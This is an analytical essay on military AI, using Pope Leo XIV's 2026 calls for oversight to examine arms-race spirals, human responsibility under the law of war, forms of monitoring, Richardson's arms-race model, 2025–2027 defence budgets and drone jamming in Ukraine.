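# Military AI, arms races and human responsibility: the case for monitoring AI in weapons and in civilian use

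## The claim about a spiral, and the terms needed to judge it

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work that once needed human perception or judgement. It sorts surveillance images, suggests targets, helps to plan operations and, in some weapons, finds and strikes a target after a person activates the weapon. Many governments are buying it while they raise their military budgets. In the public debate, people worry that rival states may push each other into a race for faster and more numerous weapons, and that it may become hard to hold anyone responsible for a death when software acts between a person's decision and the killing.

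On 14 May 2026, Pope Leo XIV expressed both worries in one paragraph of a speech at La Sapienza, Rome's largest university, and asked his audience to watch over AI in military and civilian life. Officials and campaigners with no religious stake make similar arguments, but the pope's version is short enough to examine part by part.

### The speech at La Sapienza

*Pastoral Visit of the Holy Father Leo XIV to “La Sapienza” University* (Holy See Press Office, 2026) contains the official English text of Leo's speech. Leo called the past year's growth in military spending "enormous", particularly in Europe, and refused to call it defence. He argued that such rearmament raises tension and insecurity, takes money from education and health, undermines trust in diplomacy and enriches elites. He then asked for "a watchful eye" on AI in both military and civilian use, so that it does not absolve people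 of responsibility for their choices or make conflicts worse. He said that Ukraine, Gaza and the Palestinian territories, Lebanon and Iran show how war and new technologies are evolving together in a "spiral of annihilation".

Press reports turned this into a causal claim. Winfield and Santalucia (2026) wrote in the Associated Press report *Pope Leo condemns use of AI warfare and the 'spiral of annihilation'* that, according to Leo, investments in AI and high-tech weaponry were leading the world into the spiral. Leo's own wording is looser. He mentions spending, AI and the spiral in three successive sentences, and in the last he ties the spiral to war and technology but doesn't mention budgets. The link to money is still a fair inference, because he immediately asked for "study, research and investment" to go in the opposite direction. But he gave no figures and didn't describe how military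 budgets and AI would reinforce each other.

The translations also differ on what he asked for. ANSA's *Il Papa, sbagliato chiamare difesa un riarmo che impoverisce* quotes the Italian as "Occorre inoltre vigilare" ("it is also necessary to *vigilare*"). The Catholic news site Exaudi, in *We are a desire, not an algorithm!*, translates the verb as "monitor". The National Catholic Reporter's *Pope Leo warns against AI war, tells students they are not algorithm* (2026) has the pope urging "vigilance", and the Washington Examiner's *Pope Leo frames AI warfare as moral challenge in Rome speech* (2026) has him calling for "expanded oversight". The Italian verb allows all of these. It can describe a night watchman's work or a believer keeping vigil, and Italians use the related noun, *vigilanza*, for a central bank's supervision of other banks.

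The speech alone supports reading the term as either vigilance or institutional monitoring, and the difference matters. Vigilance is a moral attitude, so anyone can adopt it but nobody can inspect it. Institutional monitoring requires somebody with a mandate, access to records and the power to act on what the records show.

Leo worried that AI systems might *de-responsabilizzare* (literally, "strip of responsibility") human choices. The Vatican's English translation uses "absolve", which suggests an excuse someone offers afterwards. The Italian also covers the moment of choice, when a person still decides but no longer treats the decision as fully their own.

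### What the encyclical adds

Leo XIV (2026) makes the fuller argument in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical. An encyclical is a type of papal letter that sets out teaching for the whole Church, and it carries far more weight than a university speech. This one is dated 15 May, the day after the visit to La Sapienza. Nation Thailand's *Pope Leo XIV calls for AI to be ‘disarmed’ in first encyclical* (2026) reports that he presented it in person on 25 May, at an event where Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, also took part.

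Paragraphs 197 to 200 deal with AI in war. Leo gives three criteria for judging a military use of AI: whether a person remains responsible for it, whether there is time for moral judgement, and whether it protects civilians. He also sets three requirements.

- **Decisions that people can reconstruct.** Every system in a war setting must allow someone to retrace how a decision came about. The reason, in the passage that The Irish Times (2026) quotes, is that "accountability and blame are not collapsed into ‘the machine’". The usual name for this property is traceability.
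- **Human control of lethal force.** Leo rules out handing "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems. The phrase reaches beyond killing, to any act of war that nobody can undo.
- **An international framework to curb the race.** States have to accept limits together.

Besides making these demands, Leo predicts in paragraph 198 that AI "can only" make conflict faster and more impersonal, lower the threshold for violence, turn defence into the prediction of threats and reduce victims to data. "Can only" rules out the possibility that better sensors and software might sometimes spare civilians by making strikes more accurate, which is the main hope of those who defend military AI. The moral demands do not depend on this prediction, since someone could expect more accurate strikes and still want a person to answer for each of them.

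Leo's most widely reported statement is that AI must be "disarmed", meaning freed from uses that serve domination, exclusion and death. At the presentation, Leo XIV (2026) compared this with the Church's long campaign for nuclear disarmament and said that any great technical power needs "adequate moral discernment and public control". That phrase covers both senses of *vigilare*, though the encyclical leans towards the institutional one. Leo writes that an appeal to ethics in the abstract is not enough, in a passage reported by the Greek outlet Dnews in *Το «μανιφέστο» του πάπα Λέοντα για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*. He wants strong legal frameworks, independent oversight, informed users and a political system that does not shirk its responsibility.

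On 30 October, Leo XIV (2026), in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, told a meeting of the Pontifical Academy for Life that many of the ethical principles for AI are already familiar but the institutions to apply them are missing. He asked for shared standards, independent supervision and clear mechanisms of accountability, so that people can examine a decision about AI, contest it and obtain a remedy for harm. He also encouraged the states meeting in Geneva in November to take concrete steps towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Some of his examples of decisions that nobody should delegate were civilian. He warned that a person whose name goes onto a list of suspects or into a border-control database risks becoming a mere piece of data.

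António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, made the same appeal in secular terms in a joint statement of August 2026. They described the autonomous targeting of humans by machines as a moral red line that the world is close to crossing (quoted in Silverman, 2026, *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*).

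### Three claims that evidence can test

Part of the argument is a moral premise, that human beings ought to answer for killing, and no experiment or budget table can confirm or refute it. The rest comes down to three claims about how the world works:

1. *The spiral claim.* AI and military investment drive each other. Larger budgets pay for military AI, and fear of a rival's AI pushes budgets up further.
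2. *The responsibility claim.* AI weakens human responsibility for the use of force, and for comparable decisions in civilian life.
3. *The monitoring claim.* Monitoring in both spheres can preserve that responsibility.

Military spending and the use of military AI can grow independently. A government might double its defence budget after a neighbour's invasion and spend the money on shells and air defence, in which case AI would have little to do with the increase. Armies might also cheaply adopt software that commercial companies developed for civilian customers, so that military AI spreads even under flat budgets. Finding either pattern would weaken the claim about a spiral without affecting the claim about responsibility.

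The claim about responsibility also needs a baseline. Soldiers bombed the wrong buildings long before AI, often in a hurry and with poor intelligence, and commanders often escaped blame. An error made with the help of AI is therefore weak evidence for the claim by itself. The claim depends on whether people who use the software understand less, check less or are held accountable for less than people who did the same job without it.

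### Two kinds of spiral

In an *arms-race spiral*, each side arms over a period of years because the other does. The usual explanation is the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe. For example, one country buys interceptors and drones to protect itself. Its neighbour cannot tell whether they are for defence, assumes the worst and buys more of its own, which the first country takes as proof that it was right to worry. This can happen even if neither country wants war. To show such a spiral, a researcher has to show that each side buys weapons in response to the other's purchases. Two budgets that rise side by side are weaker evidence, since both may be rising for other reasons, such as an actual war, lobbying by arms makers or a long period of neglect.

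*Crisis escalation* is an increase in violence, intended or not, within a single confrontation, over hours or days. AI could contribute by shortening the time leaders have to decide, by mistaking an exercise for an attack, or by recommending a harsher response than a human adviser would. This can happen without an arms race, since one false warning could cause escalation even between two states with small, stable arsenals.

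The encyclical covers both escalation, when Leo warns of faster conflict and a lower threshold for violence, and arms races, when he calls for a framework to curb competition in armaments. The speech at La Sapienza, which lists wars already under way, concerns something looser still, the growing destructiveness of fighting that has begun. The distinctions matter for policy because the remedies differ. Weapons limits backed by inspections address an arms race but do little when a radar screen shows something odd. A hotline between capitals helps in that situation, as does a rule that a person must confirm an alarm before anyone acts on it, but neither limits military budgets.

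The two can still reinforce each other. Years of competition may leave many fast systems in service that nobody has tested together, and a frightening crisis may start the next round of buying.

### Who selects the target

Public argument often treats three quite different things as "killer robots".

An *autonomous weapon system* selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once activated. Many warships carry an old and fairly uncontroversial example, a rapid-fire gun for defence against missiles. In automatic mode, its radar detects an incoming object, a computer checks the object's speed and course against set criteria, and the gun fires if they match. The crew decides to switch the gun on, but nobody chooses the particular target. The same definition covers a drone that searches a town for people to attack, so most proposals for regulation also address what the weapon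 attacks, where, and for how long.

A *decision-support system* is software that proposes targets or courses of action to a person, who formally decides. It does not fire weapons itself. A headquarters might use one to compare drone video, satellite pictures and intercepted calls, and to mark a building as a probable ammunition store. An officer then looks at the mark and the evidence behind it, and approves or rejects a strike.

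The pilot of a *remotely piloted drone* watches its video feed from elsewhere, picks the target and releases the weapon. An autopilot may hold the aircraft level or bring it home, but autonomy in flight is separate from autonomy in attack. The drone does not meet the definition of an autonomous weapon as long as the pilot chooses what to hit.

A ban on autonomous weapons would not cover decision-support systems, although the responsibility claim may apply equally to them. The difficulty with these systems is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. An officer with hundreds of marked buildings and a few seconds for each may approve them all, and a human would still formally have decided every strike. The more useful idea is *human control*, which means that a person has enough understanding, time and power to decide on, limit or stop a use of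 force. In October Leo XIV asked for control that is effective, informed and responsible, which is close to the same test.

### What the law of war asks of people

No treaty on armed conflict deals specifically with AI. The general rules of international humanitarian law apply, including three that govern attacks, and they bind every party to a war regardless of who started it.

*Distinction* means that fighters may direct attacks only at enemy combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objects. *Proportionality* forbids an attack when the civilian harm a commander expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage he anticipates. Destroying a whole inhabited apartment block to kill one sniper would normally fail this test. *Precautions in attack* require those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target,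 choose means and methods that reduce harm to civilians, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and call the attack off if the target turns out to be civilian.

The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out these rules in detail. The United States and Israel have not joined it, but the core rules bind them as customary law.

AI makes each rule harder to apply in a different way. A system that misclassifies a bakery as a depot fails at distinction, and if nobody can see why it made that classification, nobody can properly verify the target. Proportionality requires weighing lives against military advantage, and there is no formula for that. Software can estimate how many people are in a building, but someone still has to judge whether the advantage is worth their deaths. Precautions take time, and speed is one of the main things armies hope to gain from AI.

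Suppose the officer at headquarters approves the strike on the ammunition store, but the building is actually a school that the software misidentified from out-of-date records. The officer trusted a system that his superiors had approved. The programmer had never heard of the building. The commander who bought the software had seen good test results. War-crimes law generally requires a guilty state of mind, such as intent or knowledge, and perhaps none of them had one. Philosophers and lawyers call this a *responsibility gap*, meaning a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible because a machine's behaviour came between the human decision and the result.

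The gap is narrower than it first looks. The state remains liable for unlawful acts of its armed forces, whatever tools they used. A commander who fields a system he does not understand may be at fault for fielding it. Some people have suggested giving AI systems legal personality, so that the systems themselves could be held responsible. Leo XIV objects that this would obscure human responsibility and leave injured people dealing with a faceless entity. Legal personality would also do little to deter anyone, since a program cannot be imprisoned.

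The responsibility claim has two versions. The stronger is that no individual is answerable for certain harms. The weaker is that someone remains formally answerable but had too little understanding, time or power to exercise any judgement. The weaker version matches *de-responsabilizzare* better and is easier to investigate, because it leaves traces such as the number of seconds between a recommendation and an approval.

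### Three forms of monitoring

Monitoring here means watching AI in use, and it matters a great deal who does the watching.

*The operator* can monitor its own systems. An army can log what the software recommended, what data it used, who saw the recommendation, how long they looked at it and what they did next. These logs make decisions traceable, which helps mainly after the event. An army can also give a trained person the power to stop the system, which can prevent harm if that person understands what they are watching. The weakness of self-monitoring is that the organisation that made the mistake holds the evidence of it.

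*A regulator* in civilian life may be an outside public authority that demands reports from a bank or a hospital and inspects how its software treats people. The military counterparts are parliamentary committees, auditors and inspectors general, who work within limits of secrecy. Leo asks for this kind of independent oversight.

Between states, monitoring takes the form of verification, in which one state checks that another is keeping an agreement. Inspectors can count missile silos, but software is harder to check because an update can make a remotely piloted drone autonomous without changing anything on the outside.

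Success at one level does not ensure success at another. An army could keep perfect logs and show them to nobody. Its own investigators could then reconstruct every strike, but its rivals would be as suspicious as before. Operator monitoring and regulation are relevant to the claim about responsibility, but only verification does much to address an arms race. Much AI is also dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses, so a rule that covers only one sphere may no longer apply to a system that moves into the other.

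Any of the three can also become a formality. For example, if a log records only "approved by" and a name, a two-second glance would look the same as a considered decision.

### The case for responsible military AI

The main objection to the pope's argument comes from Albert (2026), a Catholic and a professor of intelligence and security studies at Augusta University. In *A Catholic Security Scholar’s Case for Responsible Military AI*, he shares the encyclical's concern for human dignity but argues that protecting that dignity requires democratic societies to be prepared to use AI responsibly in war. He wants them to keep developing AI-enhanced military capabilities, with much stronger guardrails.

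One of Albert's objections is to the encyclical's treatment of just war theory. In this Catholic tradition, war is always tragic but may be justified as legitimate defence against grave and certain aggression, if peaceful means have failed, success is a serious prospect and the war will not cause greater evils than it prevents. Leo calls the theory "outdated" in paragraph 192. Albert grants that there are good tools for settling conflicts without violence, but he doubts that they have made the idea of a just war obsolete.

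A realist can add that if one side slows its weapons so that a person can think, and the other side does not, the careful side loses engagements and perhaps the war. Restraint would then favour the aggressor, and the civilians it was meant to protect would end up under the aggressor's rule.

Leo's answer starts from an exception in the same paragraph, "without prejudice to the right to self-defense in the strictest sense", though he complains that people have used just war theory to justify any kind of war. The exception leaves a country under invasion some room to arm itself, but he does not settle how much. He also warns against a "false realism", and paragraph 198 suggests the thinking that worries him. He writes there that AI will accustom people to the idea that violence is inevitable "and needs only to be optimized". On this view, the realist's prediction helps bring about the world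 it describes, which restates the security dilemma in moral terms.

That is a reasonable warning about how races start, but it offers little to an officer who is already facing an opponent with faster weapons. The strength of the objection depends on which of the encyclical's requirements is at issue. Keeping logs slows combat almost not at all, so an army can make its decisions traceable without waiting for its enemy to do the same. The duty to spare civilians binds each side whatever the other does. Human control of each attack is a greater military disadvantage, especially when missiles arrive within seconds or an enemy jams the link between pilot and drone, and here the objection is strong. The realist objects to restraint by one side alone, so an international framework whose limits both sides observe would meet the objection, provided that each could verify the other's compliance.

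## The military build-up of 2025 and 2026: is it an arms race?

The world spent $2,887 billion on its armed forces in 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026). Spending rose by 2.9 per cent after inflation, the eleventh annual rise in a row, and was 41 per cent higher than in 2016. So Leo XIV was right that governments are spending far more. It is harder to tell whether they are reacting to each other, since budget totals don't show why governments spend.

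### Who spent more in 2025, and why

Leo singled out Europe, where military spending grew by 14 per cent to $864 billion in 2025. That figure covers the whole continent, including Russia ($190 billion) and Ukraine ($84.1 billion), so almost a third of it came from two countries at war with each other. NATO's European members spent $559 billion. Press accounts differ on what the $864 billion covers, and Military Times (2026) put it in the same sentence as a record for NATO's European members, so a reader could easily mistake it for NATO's total.

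In 2025, American military spending fell by 7.5 per cent to $954 billion, while Chinese spending rose by 7.4 per cent to an estimated $336 billion. The American fall is weak evidence against an arms race, because it came mostly from the way aid to Ukraine is counted. SIPRI counts financial military aid as spending by the donor, and the Pentagon received no new supplementary money for aid to Ukraine that year. Outside the United States, military spending rose by 9.2 per cent.

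SIPRI's researchers trace some countries' spending increases to a particular rival. Japan spent 9.7 per cent more, mainly on long-range missiles and surveillance, because it was worried about China and North Korea. Taiwan spent 14 per cent more as Chinese military drills around the island grew more complex. Algeria and Morocco both arm largely because of their long dispute over Western Sahara. Other increases have little to do with a rival's weapons. Nigeria was fighting insurgents, and Brazil was investing in naval technology and paying more for personnel. In Europe, SIPRI's researchers point to the war in Ukraine and to doubts about whether the United States would still defend its NATO allies, which may lead a government to spend more even if its enemy buys nothing new.

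The Chinese and Russian totals are estimates. China's military spending has grown for 31 years running, but its share of GDP in 2025, 1.7 per cent, was the same as its average from 2016 to 2024. Steady modernisation in a growing economy could produce that pattern, as could a policy of holding the share constant while moving money towards newer weapons. An outsider cannot tell from the total which is happening. Russia classified about 79 per cent of its national defence budget in 2025, up from 73 per cent the year before.

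Neither government publishes a figure for military AI. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), a Georgetown University study, used the Chinese military's public purchasing records from 2020 to estimate that it spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related systems. Public records leave out secret work, though, and the estimate is now old. Errors in estimates of military spending can be large. In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of the share of the Soviet economy that went to defence, although Soviet spending had not suddenly doubled.

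### The American request for drones and AI

The United States publishes much more detail. For the fiscal year that began on 1 October 2026, the Trump administration asked Congress for $1,450 billion for defence, 44 per cent more than the year before. It wanted Congress to approve $350 billion of this through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass spending by a simple majority. Almost all the new money for AI and drones is in that $350 billion.

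The *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) from the Department of War (the administration's second name for the Department of Defense) lists $102.5 billion for "next generation technology and autonomy". The largest items are $53.6 billion for drones and related systems and $46 billion for AI infrastructure, meaning computing centres in the United States and abroad, as well as smaller computers in containers for use in the field. Another $2.4 billion is for "AI-enabled deterrence", whose details are secret.

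Much of the drone money would pay for things that contain little AI. About $16.9 billion would buy uncrewed aircraft, boats and vehicles, some of which may have remote pilots. Another $14.4 billion would go to defences against drones, and $13.5 billion to supply sites and transport. Only $4.5 billion would pay for the software and controls that let groups of machines work together.

Part of the reported growth also comes from relabeling. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reported a rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion for one small office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. But a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request brings together all the department's work on uncrewed systems for the first time. A fairer baseline is the $13.4 billion the Pentagon requested for autonomous systems in fiscal year 2026. Defense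 Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems* described that as the first such request with its own category. Measured against it, the new request is four times as large. This comparison is also loose, because the department calls the new sum a multi-year investment and the two categories don't match.

The AI figure is also uncertain. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) puts the AI item at $29.5 billion, well below $46 billion. Its tables cover procurement and research but leave out operating costs.

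Congress had not approved any of this by early December 2026. The regular budget request contains only $1 billion for the autonomous warfare group. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reported that the Senate Appropriations Committee's bill would add $3 billion for the group, as part of $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone defences. In late November, Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported that Republicans did not expect the $350 billion bill to pass before Democrats take control of both chambers in January. President Trump replied in early December that his $1.5 trillion total "cannot be cut".

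The Pentagon might buy the drones even if Congress refuses to fund them. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has said the department would then consider giving up some expensive conventional weapons to pay for them. If it did, autonomous weapons would spread without a larger budget, contrary to the claim that AI and military spending drive each other up.

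### When one country's safety threatens another

John Herz, a German-born political scientist, introduced the term "security dilemma" in 1950. He argued that the dilemma arises because no higher authority can protect states from each other.

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis, an American scholar of international politics, proposed that two conditions make the dilemma more severe. The first is that attacking is easier than defending, which gives each side a reason to strike first. The second is that a state cannot tell a rival's defensive weapons from offensive ones. A country can build fortresses along its border without alarming its neighbors, because a fortress cannot invade. Tanks are more alarming because they can be used to invade as well as to defend.

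It is very hard to tell whether software is meant for attack or defence. The computing centres in the American request could run a program that tracks incoming missiles or one that plans an invasion, and they would look the same from a satellite. It is less clear whether AI makes attack easier. Cheap drones have helped Ukrainian defenders stop armoured columns, but have also let both armies hit targets far behind the front.

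### Richardson's model of an arms race

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker who drove ambulances in the First World War, expressed the same reasoning in two equations. Let x and y be the military spending of two countries:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left side of each equation is the rate at which one country's spending changes. For the first country, k measures how strongly it reacts to its rival's spending, and a measures how strongly the burden of its own spending holds it back. The constant g covers whatever would push spending up even if the rival had no weapons. Richardson thought mainly of grievances, but g can also stand for ambition or for a war with somebody else. The letters l, b and h have the same meanings for the second country.

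The two budgets settle at a stable level when the combined restraint (ab) is greater than the combined reaction (kl). If kl is greater and both countries have some grievance, each increase leads to a larger one. Spending then grows until something outside the model stops it, such as bankruptcy, a treaty or a war.

If two countries have the same coefficients and spend the same amount, both equations reduce to dx/dt = (k − a)x + g. When k is less than a, spending settles at x = g/(a − k). With invented values of a = 0.5 and g = 10, in arbitrary units, it settles at 10/0.2 = 50 if k = 0.3 and at 10/0.05 = 200 if k = 0.45, so a 50% stronger reaction quadruples the budget. If k = 0.6, which is greater than a, spending never settles. Each country adds 15 a year when it spends 50, and 30 a year when it spends 200.

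Rising budgets therefore don't prove that a race is out of control. Suppose the two countries' spending is stable at 50 and a new fear raises k from 0.3 to 0.45. Their spending will more than double in ten years, to about 109, and will still be rising towards a new stable level. The 41 per cent rise in world spending since 2016 is compatible with either a stable level or a runaway race.

The same budget can also have quite different causes:

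| Reaction (k) | Restraint (a) | Other pressures (g) | Spending settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 10 | 50 |
| 0.45 | 0.5 | 10 | 200 |
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 10 | 200 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 100 | 200 |

In the last row, each country spends 200 for its own reasons, without regard to the other. An observer who saw only the totals might easily call this an arms race.

Richardson tested his model on the military budgets of 1909 to 1913, with France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. The annual increase in the combined budgets grew almost in a straight line with their total, as the equations predict for an unstable pair. But five years of budgets give only four increases, and many other theories would fit four points.

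### Where AI might change the coefficients

AI could raise k if it makes a rival's strength harder to judge. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was building far more long-range missiles than the United States, but by the end of 1961 analysts had counted the launchers in satellite photographs and found only a handful. Satellite photographs of a data centre don't show how good its software is, so a cautious planner may assume the worst and react more strongly to each dollar the rival spends. AI could also lower k if it is easier to keep secret, because a government can't react to a system it doesn't know about.

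AI could also lower *a* by shifting part of the cost away from the defence budget. Private companies already pay for much of the research behind military AI because they expect to sell the results to civilian customers. The Department of War wants more private money. Its AI request includes computing facilities that contractors would own and run, and the department is separately asking for $20 billion to support loans that would "crowd in private capital" to the wider defence industry.

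Governments can weaken this restraint without AI. In 2025, according to SIPRI, Germany exempted military spending above 1 per cent of GDP from its constitutional borrowing limit, and its military spending rose by 24 per cent that year. In the United States, Congress's reluctance to pass the $350 billion bill is the sort of resistance *a* represents, though part of the dispute is about procedure. But the Senate Appropriations Committee recommended about $92 billion more than the administration's regular request.

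Nobody has measured either effect. To estimate k and a for military AI, a researcher would need many years of comparable spending figures from both sides. Only two American budget requests have included a category for autonomy, and its contents differed between them. China and Russia publish no such category, and defence budgets do not include private research. It is plausible that AI pushes the coefficients in the direction Leo fears, but this is still a hypothesis.

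### Have arms races led to war?

Whether the build-up is an arms race matters because, in one study, most great-power disputes that followed an arms race ended in war. In *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979), the political scientist Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. He multiplied the two sides' rates of growth in military spending to decide which disputes had followed an arms race. War broke out in 23 of the 28 disputes that had, and in 3 of the other 71.

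The contrast is very large, but critics soon found reasons to distrust it. Wallace counted each pair of opponents separately, so the two world wars supplied a large part of his evidence. His multiplication could also produce a high score when one country was arming very fast and the other only slowly. In *Arms Races and Escalation: A Closer Look* (1983), Paul Diehl merged disputes that belonged to the same conflict and counted a mutual build-up only if both sides had raised spending by at least 8 per cent a year on average over the previous three years. On his coding, 3 of 12 disputes with a mutual build-up led to war (25 per cent), compared with 10 of 74 without one (about 14 per cent). With so few wars, the difference could easily be due to chance.

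Susan Sample's *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) re-examined the disagreement. She noticed that several of the disputes Diehl had counted as peaceful came only a few years before the same countries went to war. After allowing for other influences, she found that disputes during a mutual build-up were more likely to escalate. In her later work, this link was clear before 1945 but not in the nuclear age, the period that matters most for China, Russia and the United States.

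All three studies started from disputes, so their data left out any arms race that frightened both sides into not quarrelling at all. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison dealt with this problem in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (2005) by identifying arms races between long-standing rivals first and then looking for disputes and wars. Rivals in an arms race had more of both than other rivals.

That still doesn't show that the weapons caused the wars. Two governments that hate each other are likely to arm and also likely to fight, so hostility may explain both. *Just Part of the Game?* (Rider, Findley and Diehl, 2011) examined this objection and found the connection between arms races and war mainly in rivalries that had already lasted a long time. This suggests that the history between two countries matters at least as much as their latest weapons purchases. War can also cause countries to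 arm. Ukraine's military spending grew about sixteenfold between 2016 and 2025, chiefly because Russia invaded it.

The evidence supports a modest version of the pope's fear. A mutual build-up between old enemies is a warning sign of war and may add to the danger. Wallace's original figures greatly overstate how often such build-ups end in war.

### The deterrence reply

Deterrence theorists instead conclude from the same history that an aggressor attacks when it expects to win easily, and that a country that lets its forces decline therefore makes war more likely. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, made this argument for the $350 billion at an army conference in October, saying the money would "reestablish deterrence" (Defense Daily, *Hegseth Pushes For Reconciliation With At Least $350 Billion For Defense*, 2026). More than $50 billion of that sum was for uncrewed systems.

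The spiral and deterrence views assume different values for l and h in Richardson's equations. In the spiral view, the rival arms mainly because it is afraid, so l is large and restraint by one side will calm the other. In the deterrence view, the rival arms because it wants something, so h is large and l is close to zero. Restraint would then leave the rival's spending unchanged and weaken its victim. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis concluded that neither view is right in general, and that the correct policy depends on the other side's intentions, which are what governments find hardest to know.

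Europe's recent experience gives the deterrence view some support. Germany spent only 1.1 per cent of its GDP on defence in 2016, and low European budgets did not prevent Russia from invading Ukraine, though higher spending might not have prevented it either.

Gibler and his colleagues found that rivals in an arms race had more wars than other rivals, which is evidence against the claim that weapons reliably keep the peace. A defender of deterrence can answer that these are averages, and that a race between equals differs from a democracy's effort to catch up with an aggressor. The defender can also cite the Cold War, in which the two superpowers armed for forty years without fighting each other directly. This is a serious answer, but it depends heavily on nuclear weapons, and nobody knows whether drones or software deter anyone in the same way.

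### Scharre's case against calling it a race

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that competition in military AI was not an arms race by the usual definition. Scholars normally reserve the term for rivals whose military spending grows abnormally fast in competition with each other. Scharre cited an estimate that the Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, roughly 0.7 per cent of its budget. He also argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, so a country can adopt it in many ways without building more weapons.

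On paper, the American request for 2027 contradicts the first part of this argument. The $102.5 billion for AI and autonomy is about 7 per cent of the total, and even the $46 billion for AI infrastructure is more than 3 per cent. These categories are broader than the one Scharre used, but definitions alone cannot explain so large a difference.

Congress is likely to pass a budget much more like 2021's. The Pentagon plans to spend $58.5 billion on AI and joint command networks, according to MeriTalk, and $46 billion of that is for the AI infrastructure in the reconciliation request. The remaining $12.5 billion would be a little over 1 per cent of the regular budget, and it pays for command networks as well as AI. Scharre's claim about size therefore holds if the reconciliation bill fails, but would need serious revision if it passes.

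An arms race also needs two sides. Diehl's test offers a rough check based on total military budgets, requiring both sides to average at least 8 per cent growth over three years. China and the United States fail it. American spending fell in 2025, and China's 7.4 per cent rise that year was its largest in a decade, so China cannot have averaged 8 per cent over any three recent years. This result does not rule out a race in military AI, because China could be moving money into it very quickly while its total spending grows slowly.

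Germany and Russia pass the test. German spending has grown by more than 10 per cent in each of the last three years. Russian spending rose by only 5.9 per cent in 2025, but SIPRI's earlier fact sheets gave increases of 24 per cent for 2023 and 38 per cent for 2024. So Leo had some reason to single out Europe. However, the cause there is a land war, and SIPRI mostly describes Russia buying large numbers of cheap weapons to replace its losses. Drones are an important part of that, but there is little sign that fear of a rival's AI is causing the rise in spending.

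Scharre thought military AI could be dangerous even without an arms race, because countries might rush untested systems into service for fear of falling behind, and might hand decisions to machines to keep up with the speed of an enemy's machines. Both can happen on a small budget. The Pentagon is already reorganising around these weapons, although the funding is in doubt. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported plans for a new Autonomous Warfare Command, under a four-star commander, by October 2027.

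### What would show that one side is reacting to the other

Timing would be the most useful evidence. If China displayed a new kind of drone swarm and American spending on defences against swarms rose the following year, while unrelated budget lines stayed flat, the natural explanation would be that the United States was reacting to China. The case would be stronger if this happened several times and each side responded to the other's cuts as well as its increases. Checking this requires figures for particular weapons over many years, and only the United States comes close to publishing them.

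A comparison with countries that have no such rival would also help. If Brazil buys military drones as eagerly as Japan does, then falling drone prices probably explain more of Japan's purchases than fear of China does. The timing of a purchase is not enough to show that one country is reacting to another's purchases. After India and Pakistan fought in May 2025, Pakistan ordered new aircraft and missiles from China, and India raised its planned capital spending on military aircraft by half. Both governments may have been responding to the fighting rather than to each other's orders.

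Official explanations are weaker evidence, because officials who want money have a reason to mention an enemy. The American explanations are mixed. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Trump justified his $1.5 trillion by "these very troubled and dangerous times" and named no rival. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* names China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but also cites munitions shortages that America's own operations in 2026 had exposed. The Department of War says its drone programme draws on lessons from recent conflicts, which suggests it is imitating what has worked in wars fought by others.

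The dispute in Congress may provide a small test. If Congress does not approve the $350 billion and Chinese purchases of military AI then slow down, that would be some evidence that China was reacting to the United States. If the purchases continue at the same pace, it becomes more likely that the two countries are modernising in parallel. Outsiders would have to judge this largely from purchasing records like those the Georgetown researchers used, and the Chinese military decides which of those to publish.

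## Drones in Ukraine: how jamming pushes weapons towards autonomy

The war in Ukraine shows each side reacting to the other much more clearly than military budgets do. Both armies recover the enemy's drones, take them apart and adapt their own within months. One series of adaptations began when jamming cut pilots' radio links to their drones, and it has led both armies to test weapons that choose their own targets.

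### Jamming and the fibre-optic cable

Much of the fighting relies on first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers into the target while watching video from an onboard camera. An FPV drone needs two radio signals, one carrying video to the pilot and another carrying the pilot's commands back. The pilot decides where to look, what to hit and whether to turn away at the last second.

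A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies a drone uses, so the pilot's picture breaks up and commands no longer reach the drone. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, studies military AI at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In a CSIS study that Breaking Defense (2025) quoted, she put the success rate of ordinary piloted drones at only 10 to 20 per cent. Two reasons are jamming and a shortage of skilled pilots.

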